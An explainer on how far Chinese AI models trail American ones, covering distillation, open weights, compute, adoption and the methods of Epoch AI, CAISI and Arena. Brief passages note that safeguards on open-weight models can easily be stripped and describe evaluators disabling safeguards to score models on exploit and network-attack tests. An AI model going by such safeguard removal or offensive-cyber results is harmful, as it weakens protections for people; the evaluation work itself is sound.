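# The US lead over China in artificial intelligence: its size, and the evidence on distillation, open-source diffusion and deployment speed

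## What does it mean for one country to lead in AI?

The US lead over China in artificial intelligence is how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones. American companies have built the most capable models since at least 2023, with Chinese companies some months behind. US officials treat keeping that lead as a matter of national security. Others argue that it matters less than it seems, because Chinese developers learn from American models or use openly published work, or because China puts AI to use sooner. Judging these arguments requires knowing how models are made, who makes the main ones, and what people mean by "lead".

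### How developers build and compare models

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, computer code or instructions for other software. A model's parameters, or weights, are a very large set of numbers that determine its output for any given input. The developer starts with random weights and runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning.

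This general training produces a model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers make it a better one through post-training. They train the model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks such as repairing a program or solving an equation and receives a reward for success. Reasoning, coding and tool use depend heavily on post-training. The example answers can come from anywhere, including a rival's model. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

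Every stage needs compute, the computing power for training a model, running experiments or serving users. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations per second, the number of calculations a chip or a building full of chips can do in a second. Compute is scarce, so a company serving many customers may have less for training its next model.

Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Public questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, so held-out benchmarks use private ones. High scores can mislead for other reasons too. In an interview for DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center think tank, likened distillation to schools teaching pupils to pass tests, which may produce excellent marks but little understanding.

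A developer with a finished model must also decide whether to release its weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. Customers use these models over the internet, and the company can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Many writers call such models "open source", which often overstates how open they are, since the training data and code may stay private.

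A model whose weights are free to download can still cost money to run. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made this point about the Chinese model Kimi K3 in the Council's July 2026 interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. K3 is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop. It needs advanced chips in a data centre, almost all of them American, and its maker charges $3 per million tokens to use the model through its own service. McGuire also noted that the chief risk of open weights is that anyone with a copy can easily remove the model's safeguards.

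### The main developers

In the United States, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Five Chinese developers come up often. DeepSeek, a startup, shook stock markets worldwide in January 2025 with its R1 model, because R1 cost less than similar American models and came close enough to challenge them, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen family. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi, and Z.ai makes GLM. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) lists the fifth developer, MiniMax, with DeepSeek and Moonshot as the main Chinese suppliers of open models worldwide.

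The two groups make money differently. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their high-end products, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. By March 2026 other people had made more than 100,000 derivative models from Qwen. But the AI revenue of China's six leading firms is about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from a research institute that tracks the industry. DW reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot hoped to do the same. All four therefore have a reason to impress investors when they describe their own models or a rival's.

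### Four things that "lead" can mean

Leading in AI can mean having the best model, the most compute, the widest use, or the fastest fielding in military and state bodies. Fielding a system means putting it into regular use by the people it is for, as opposed to buying, testing or announcing it. A country can lead in some of these and not others.

Leading in AI usually means having the best model, and few people doubt that the United States is ahead in this sense. In *America and China*, published in November 2026 by the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang calls the American lead "undisputed". People disagree about the capability lag, the time between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. Wang puts it at six to nine months, while Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two or three months. Rankings also change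 quickly. ABC News noted that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one testing company's list in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after several American companies had released new models.

The American advantage in compute is larger and easier to see. *China vs US* (2026), an Al Jazeera explainer reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, uses Epoch AI's data to put the US share of the world's AI computing power at nearly three-quarters and China's at just over 14%. Epoch AI later estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The number of data centres is a less useful measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 in the United States, over ten times as many as in any other country, but that includes data centres of every kind, and Al Jazeera found only 84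 dedicated to AI.

Use is harder to define because it can mean who uses AI or which models they choose. The best-known figures on who uses AI come from Microsoft. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reported that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese were using AI tools. China still has more users, because its working-age population is more than four times as large. Microsoft starts from activity on Windows computers and adjusts for what that leaves out, so its estimate for China, where many people get online by phone, depends heavily on the adjustment. By the second quarter of 2026, the American share had risen to 33.0%, the 21st highest in the world, according to *微软报告* ("Microsoft report") by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

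China looks much stronger if one counts models instead of people. War on the Rocks put Chinese models at 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 and 30% by the end of 2025. According to Al Jazeera, models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and the Chinese internet company Tencent were the top three by tokens processed in September 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. But OpenRouter's figures cover only its own traffic, so they leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, and developers who compare models are probably more sensitive to price than most.

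Evidence on fielding is the thinnest. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, had said in April that China's military was already using AI to boost its combat power. In the Senate testimony it quoted, Paparo was more cautious, saying that he thinks Chinese commanders see AI as a way to speed up targeting and help them read an adversary's intentions. Neither the paraphrase nor the quotation gives a number of units or a date, or compares China's military with the American one.

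The same use of AI can count towards either country's lead, depending on the measure. Suppose an insurance company in Ohio downloads the Chinese model Qwen, adapts it to sort claims and runs it on American chips in a data centre in Virginia. This counts as a gain for the United States in a table of national adoption, but for China in a table of whose models people use. It has no bearing on which country has the best model. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that comparisons of adoption credit the United States with success that rests partly on Chinese models.

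The two countries also may not want the same kind of lead. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution scholar, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to work, not to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities (Chan, 2026). Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world as the Chinese priorities, and traces them partly to a shortage of compute and capital. These priorities might change if the shortage eased. The same analysis acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about general intelligence, and a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that China's latest five-year plan puts AI first among its "frontier technologies".

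### Three claims about what the lead is worth

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the White House say Chinese developers keep up through distillation, which here means training on the outputs of American models without permission. Beijing calls the claim baseless. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* accepts that distillation may have helped but considers it "likely only a partial factor". The accusers have something to gain, because American AI companies want the government to regulate the practice, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

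The open-source claim is that advances spread through published research and downloadable models, so no country can keep them to itself for long. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that openness lets Chinese laboratories use developers worldwide to test and improve their models. McGuire instead attributes China's position mainly to American chips and to data taken from American models.

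The deployment claim is that China puts AI into use faster than the United States, whoever invents it. Asia Times summarises it as "America is building AI; China is deploying it", and CNAS says the Chinese Communist Party regards advanced AI as essential to military modernisation and political control. CSIS counters the general claim with a McKinsey survey that found Greater China and North America level in commercial use. Business surveys cannot settle whether the claim holds for armies and ministries, where it matters most to governments.

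### Why the size of the lead matters

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and the case for them depends on the size and source of the US lead. McGuire argues that distillation can replace only part of the training process, so Washington should deny China the compute needed for the rest. In its analysis, the Asia Society objects that the gap narrowed while the controls grew tighter. This counts against the expectation that the controls would widen the gap, but it doesn't show how much further China would have advanced without them.

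The lead also determines how much time there is for caution. If a safety rule adds two months of testing before release, an American company with an eight-month lead can comply and stay in front, but a two-month lead would disappear. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yet a short lead can also be a reason for more caution. McGuire expects open-weight models to pose significant risks once they match Anthropic's Mythos, which can break into companies' computer systems without human help. American rules can keep Mythos behind Anthropic's controls but cannot recall a Chinese model that thousands of people have downloaded, so defenders have roughly as long to prepare as Chinese models take to catch up.

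In talks between the two governments, each side's view of the gap affects what it will concede. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because the United States was ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent belongs to the government that claims the lead, and China has its own motives for talking. ABC News reported that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had warned of AI-assisted hacking and threats to the country's political security. After the May summit, Beijing announced a dialogue on AI while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By November Bessent was describing plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. At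 that month's summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described new friction over chip restrictions at the same meeting.

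The main events came in this order:

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- April 2026: DeepSeek previews its V4 model, and the White House accuses China of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and China announces the AI dialogue.
- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3 and, eleven days later, its weights.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.
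- November 2026: the two presidents meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year, with another due in Miami in December.

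## How is the gap between American and Chinese models measured?

Three estimates of the gap were circulating in spring 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's technical report, put its new V4 Pro model three to six months behind the best American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the same model about eight months behind. Stanford HAI put the best Chinese model, then one from TikTok's owner ByteDance, 2.7% behind the best American one. All three figures were calculated correctly, but they come from different tests and different arithmetic, and the 2.7% means very little.

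### Epoch AI's lag in months

To express a gap in months, a researcher first needs one scale that covers old and new models. Few of them have taken the same tests, because a benchmark stops being useful once every good model scores near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by fitting one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

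score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%, and as C rises above D, it approaches 100%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit the real scores. Even if a model from 2023 and one from 2025 have no benchmarks in common, they can be compared through other models that were tested on some of each one's benchmarks.

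The equation determines only the relative distances between models. Adding 10 to every C and every D, for example, would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose where the scale starts and how big a point is. Epoch AI's public version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations.

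Epoch AI then converts the scores into a gap in months. For each day since 2023, its researchers take the best Chinese score so far and find the last date when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap is the time since that date. On 1 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The best American score had risen more than a point above that on 16 April, when OpenAI released o3 (146.8), so the gap was about seven and a half months. The gap has averaged seven months since 2023.

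Small errors in the scores can change this lag a lot. If Qwen3-Max had scored 146 instead of about 145, it would have counted as level with o3, and the lag would have been under five months. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max is 139.8 to 153.2, so it could be worse than a small OpenAI model from January 2025 or better than GPT-5.2. Two other Chinese models with narrower ranges scored within a quarter of a point of it, so 145 is probably about right. Even so, the lag on any one day is less reliable than the average over three years.

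Ho and colleagues also concede that one number cannot capture what a model can do. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those scored, funded the research and employs two of the five authors. The code is public, so others can rerun the analysis.

### CAISI's item response model

CAISI takes its method from educational testing. In item response theory, a statistician starts with a table of pupils' right and wrong answers and works out both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the pupils. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

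p = σ(θ − δ)

CAISI's equation is nearly the same as Epoch AI's, but it omits the steepness term and applies to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. The data differ more, because Epoch AI includes many results that other people obtained under varying conditions, while CAISI runs the tests itself and controls the agent software and the number of tokens a model may use.

CAISI gives equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It weights the benchmarks within each domain equally too. Mathematics has three benchmarks, so each counts for a third as much as a benchmark that is the only one in its domain.

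CAISI rescales its scores for publication so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 3^2.3, or 12.5, times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, with odds of 1 to 1, GPT-5.5 has odds of 12.5 to 1 and succeeds about 93% of the time.

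The same 460-point gap produces a much smaller difference in success rates on an easy task. If V4 succeeds 90% of the time, the equation predicts 99% for GPT-5.5, a difference of nine percentage points. Two models can therefore have almost the same score on an easy test and still differ greatly in ability.

To express the gap in months, CAISI compares V4's scores with those of earlier American models. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. CAISI also draws a straight line through each country's record-setting models, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the lines start with OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to reason at length before answering. The lines move apart over time, as Brand and Lambert (2026) observed in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, so a single figure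 of eight months leaves out that trend.

### Arena's votes and the 2.7%

Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, ranks models by users' votes. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the one they prefer. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking, and that a statistical model called Bradley-Terry turns them into ratings. The chance that one AI model beats another depends on the difference between their ratings, following an S-shaped curve.

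In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an Arena rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, according to Stanford HAI. Arena's scale is modeled on the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. At a 39-point lead, voters are expected to prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−39/400))).

Stanford HAI reached 2.7% by dividing the 39-point gap by the Chinese model's score of 1,464. This only makes sense on a scale with a real zero, like weight or price, and Arena's zero is arbitrary. Arena multiplies its raw results by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings, and describes this as "a purely cosmetic transformation". Without the added 1,000, the two models would score 503 and 464, and the American lead would be 8.4%. If Arena added 5,000 instead, the lead would be 0.7%. The American model's win rate would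 be 56% in each case. Scores can vary widely even for similar models. Sample output published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, puts DeepSeek's R1-0528 at 1,074, while the AI Index puts the original R1 at 1,400.

The percentage is more misleading when compared with older figures. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%", from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in 2023. The 2023 figures are differences in test scores, so they cannot be compared with 2.7%, which is a share of an Arena rating. Arena's ratings show a much smaller gap than in 2023, but they show it growing again. In February 2025 R1 trailed the best American model by five points, which means each would win about half of their head-to-head comparisons.

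Stanford HAI concluded that the gap in performance had "effectively closed". This fairly describes how much Arena's visitors like the models' answers. But Stanford HAI also warned that people may not prefer the correct answer, and that length and style can sway them. The ratings it used include Arena's style correction, which adjusts for an answer's length and its number of headings, lists and bold phrases (LMSYS, 2024).

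Selective reporting of scores is harder to correct. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented it on Arena, along with undisclosed private testing. Together, these practices let a developer try several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Arena acknowledges that companies test unreleased models there under codenames, and describes this as giving the public early access. It also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

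### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It ran the model on rented American chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and the maximum amount of reasoning. These are the results on all nine benchmarks:

| Domain | Benchmark | What it asks for | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solving difficult hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
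| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real faults in public software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level multiple choice | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
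| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Unfamiliar abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition problems | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | School competition problems | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | School competition problems | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall score | | | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

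V4 scores within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test. All the models score at least 90%, so these tests can hardly separate them. The gap is widest on the hacking puzzles (39 points), PortBench (34) and ARC-AGI-2 (33). V4's hacking score is the least certain of the three, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

CAISI contrasted these results with DeepSeek's published ones, which it read as putting V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. DeepSeek's own conclusion was more modest. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. From this the company inferred a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months", an estimate that covers only reasoning. For work as a software agent, DeepSeek reported that V4 approached the level of Opus 4.5 in internal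 tests. Anthropic had released that model five months earlier, in November 2025.

A comparison with Opus 4.6 explains most of the disagreement. V4 scores within five points of Opus 4.6 on six of CAISI's nine tests and is ahead on four of those six. It trails by 14 to 17 points on the other three (the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2). CAISI's domain weighting gives those three about half the total weight. If every test counted equally, they would carry a third, and the lag would probably be shorter.

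The size of the gap therefore depends on what the model is used for. V4 performs about as well as DeepSeek said on competition mathematics and science questions, but CAISI's estimate of eight months is a better guide to its performance on unfamiliar puzzles and long programming tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, similarly argues that describing the gap between open and closed models as a single "distance" hides which capabilities the models have.

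### Objections to CAISI's test

Anyone can download V4 and run it on the public benchmarks, but outsiders cannot check its PortBench result because the test is private and only CAISI has it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which CAISI is part of, recommends a partial remedy in its guidance, which is for evaluators to publish transcripts or a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest secret. CAISI published neither with its evaluation of V4, but promised to describe PortBench in more detail later.

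Every held-out benchmark has this drawback, but CAISI's result does not depend on PortBench alone. The gap is almost exactly as large on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which is outside the government. CAISI built the hacking benchmark itself but lists it as public.

CAISI also has an interest in the result. NIST requires it to assess the capabilities of "adversary AI systems" and calls the centre a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Even if its scores are accurate, CAISI could favour American models by choosing tests they do well on. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select any based on results.

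This rules out dropping a test because V4 did well on it, but CAISI could still have chosen tests that suit American models in the first place. The set of tests also changes between evaluations. By July 2026, CAISI's table of results included a second hacking benchmark and no longer included ARC-AGI-2. Some outside support comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, an American ally. Like CAISI, AISI matched a later Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to Opus 4.6, and it did so using its own short hacking tasks.

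A third possibility is that CAISI set V4 up badly. CAISI tested for this by reproducing the score that DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, which shows that the model was answering questions properly. The check is weaker evidence for PortBench and the hacking puzzles, where a model works as an agent over many steps and its score also depends on the agent software and token limit. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' for such reasons. It used the same agent software for every model, which favors models that work well with that software, whichever country they come from.

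The cost comparison can also be questioned, because it includes only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI excluded the others because they did much worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost much more per token. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The prices help explain this range, since DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for the text a model reads ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens) and less for the text it writes ($3.48 against $4.50).

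This filter deliberately excludes the expensive American models against which V4 would look cheapest, so it doesn't show a company choosing between V4 and GPT-5.5 how much it would save. CAISI can reply that GPT-5.4 mini and V4 have similar overall scores (749 and 800), so the comparison shows which developer charges less for roughly this level of ability. That is a reasonable thing to measure, and DeepSeek is usually cheaper.

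### Release dates, unreleased models and public tests

Any lag in months depends on when companies release their models. Under Epoch AI's method, the gap grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly. A headline written the day after such a release will show a smaller gap than one written the day before, although the laboratories have hardly changed. Trend lines avoid these jumps but are slow to show a real change of pace.

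The measured gap also depends on the index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind the US frontier on one popular index and 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. The first index gives more than half its weight to agent and short coding tasks.

These gaps are all backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A forward-looking gap is how long China will take to reach the current American level, and it is longer than the backward-looking gap if American progress has recently sped up. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about eleven months after its launch. That estimate extrapolates a trend, so it is much less certain than a gap between two existing models.

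Mythos Preview also shows how unreleased models make the gap harder to measure. Anthropic's staff had access to a version by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April, and even then Anthropic did not offer it to the general public. CAISI's chart for the V4 evaluation covered only publicly released models, while its July results included Mythos Preview. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, for instance to test their safety, lags based on release dates understate the gap. Few people outside the companies know how long either side waits.

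Developers also train their models to do well on public tests. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, they improve on each new benchmark until scores approach the maximum, and then people lose interest in it. The practice is not limited to China. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of Llama 4 for leaderboards and possibly training on test questions, which Meta disputed. Distillation may further inflate scores on public tests if it raises them more than scores on private ones.

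SemiAnalysis argues that the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A leading laboratory pulls ahead by finding a new way to make models more useful, first with larger models, then with reasoning, then with agents. Researchers write benchmarks for the new skill, and the followers catch up on those benchmarks. Most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, so China will look closer in a comparison made late in a cycle, on that cycle's benchmarks, than in one made just after the next advance.

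## How far behind are the best Chinese models?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The lag has ranged from four to fourteen months, and an American model has led Epoch's index throughout. Estimates published in 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months, partly because the gap changed during the year and partly because people measured different things.

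### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking

The gap usually narrows when a strong Chinese model comes out and widens with the next American releases. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's scale. OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days later, scored 141.0, close enough for the margins of error to overlap. In April OpenAI's o3 reached 146.8, more than seven points above R1. In July a new version of Alibaba's Qwen3 cut the gap to about two points, scoring 145.3 against 147.4 for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI.

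The best Chinese score then stayed flat. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, released between September and December 2025, all scored about 145. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November, nearly nine points ahead.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Kimi K3* that R1 was about eight months behind, though many people took it as proof that China had caught up. American companies had only just begun to train models to reason at length, so DeepSeek could follow quickly and cheaply, and it released R1 shortly before several new American models. Epoch AI's scores don't support so long a lag, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading American model of June 2024, scored 130, nine points below R1.

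CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model yet, though only a modest improvement on a DeepSeek model from August. K2 Thinking did best on exam questions and worst as an agent. It scored 93% on one set of competition mathematics, a point above GPT-5, but solved only 40% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. It fixed 56% of software bugs, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released almost six months earlier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro showed the same pattern the following spring, when CAISI put it eight months behind.

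### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. A month later, CAISI (2026) reported that the model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and that its hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. These matches imply a lag of about six months in overall ability and about four months in hacking.

V4 Pro had matched GPT-5 only two months earlier. Since GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5, the best Chinese models appear to have covered four months of American progress in two. The gain looks smaller in the individual scores. In CAISI's full assessment, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points on seven of the eight tests they both took, including PortBench, the private programming test, where V4 Pro is slightly ahead (44% to 42%). On the eighth, a set of hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score at 32%.

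A small improvement in a Chinese model can cut the lag by months because GPT-5.2 scored only slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale, 152 against 150. CAISI also changed its set of tests between the two evaluations, which may account for some of the difference in their results.

Z.ai made the bolder claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI's results do not support this. Opus 4.8 scored 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, and GLM-5.2 scored 75%. On PortBench the scores were 61% and 42%, and even the older Opus 4.6 scored well above GLM-5.2. CAISI again checked its set-up, this time by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores, but both were for exam questions, not agent work.

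The measured lag also depends on the length of the task. On short hacking tasks, Britain's AISI matched GLM-5.2 to a four-month-old American model. Mowshowitz reports that on a long simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI had put the lag at six to ten months in 2025, so it was getting shorter. Mowshowitz doubts this means much, because American models were also improving faster. Four to seven months in 2026 may cover about as much progress as six to ten months did in 2025.

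### Kimi K3

Estimates of the gap varied widely after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI" and put the gap at "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Nathan Lambert, who has spent years building open models, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Mowshowitz, who worries about the risks of open models, thought it was at least four months and probably six.

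The evidence at the time pointed in several directions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and combines the results into an "Intelligence Index", placed K3 close behind the leaders, while other measures put it higher or much lower:

| Measure | Kimi K3's result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's ranking for front-end code (the visible part of a website) | First | Interconnects |
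| Index from the testing company Vals AI | Second | Interconnects |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | Third, three points behind Claude Fable 5 | Interconnects, Artificial Analysis |
| Preliminary, unofficial ECI score | Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Mowshowitz |
| Researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, from mathematics done without step-by-step reasoning | About eight months behind | Mowshowitz |

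Much of the disagreement arises because people trust different indexes. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That would put K3 only weeks behind the best American models, as Fedasiuk concluded. But on the ECI, K3 scored below Opus 4.7, which implies a lag of five or six months.

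K3's preliminary ECI score also fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend, which is evidence against a sudden leap. Mowshowitz attributes many of K3's gains to its size. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model so far, and Moonshot cannot repeat such an increase every few months. He also notes that Moonshot ran all its published benchmarks at maximum effort, so everyday users may see weaker results.

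The gap in ECI scores between K3 and Claude Fable 5 equals roughly four months of progress, an estimate between these extremes. K3's reported score was 158, and Claude Fable 5's was 163. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points take about 5/14 of a year.

That figure could easily be wrong by two months. At this rate one ECI point equals 26 days, and the margin of error on a score is often two or three points either way. Fourteen points a year is also an average, and American scores rise in jumps, so the leaders may have taken more or less than four months to get from 158 to 163. scaling01's figure of 5.3 months, also based on a preliminary ECI score, is within that two-month margin.

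### The joint British and American cyber test

K3's results on hacking tasks support the longer estimates. AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published the results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get towards exploiting known faults in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 on 24%. In CAISI's earlier assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%.

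The gap was largest at the final and most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. K3 did this on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did it on an average of 20. A model can therefore score respectably for partial progress without completing any of the attacks.

The second test simulated an attack on a small company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

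The evaluators called these results preliminary. K3's overall cyber rating relied on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' ratings. The evaluators also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public would get less help from those models, while anyone can run K3 and remove its safeguards. The test is therefore a fair comparison of ability, but it doesn't show which models would be most useful to a criminal. The simulated network was also undefended, which made the task easier for every model.

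### New American models and a harder index

K3's high ranking did not last. In the first three days of September, American companies released four new models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A week later, non-Chinese models held the top six places on Artificial Analysis's list, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 seventh and K3 ninth, according to 范 (2026), in *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* ("How will MiniMax achieve AGI?"). The new releases may explain only part of K3's fall, because Artificial Analysis also revised its index on 4 September. It added harder tasks, gave more weight to private tests and dropped GPQA-Diamond, on which the best models had little room left to improve.

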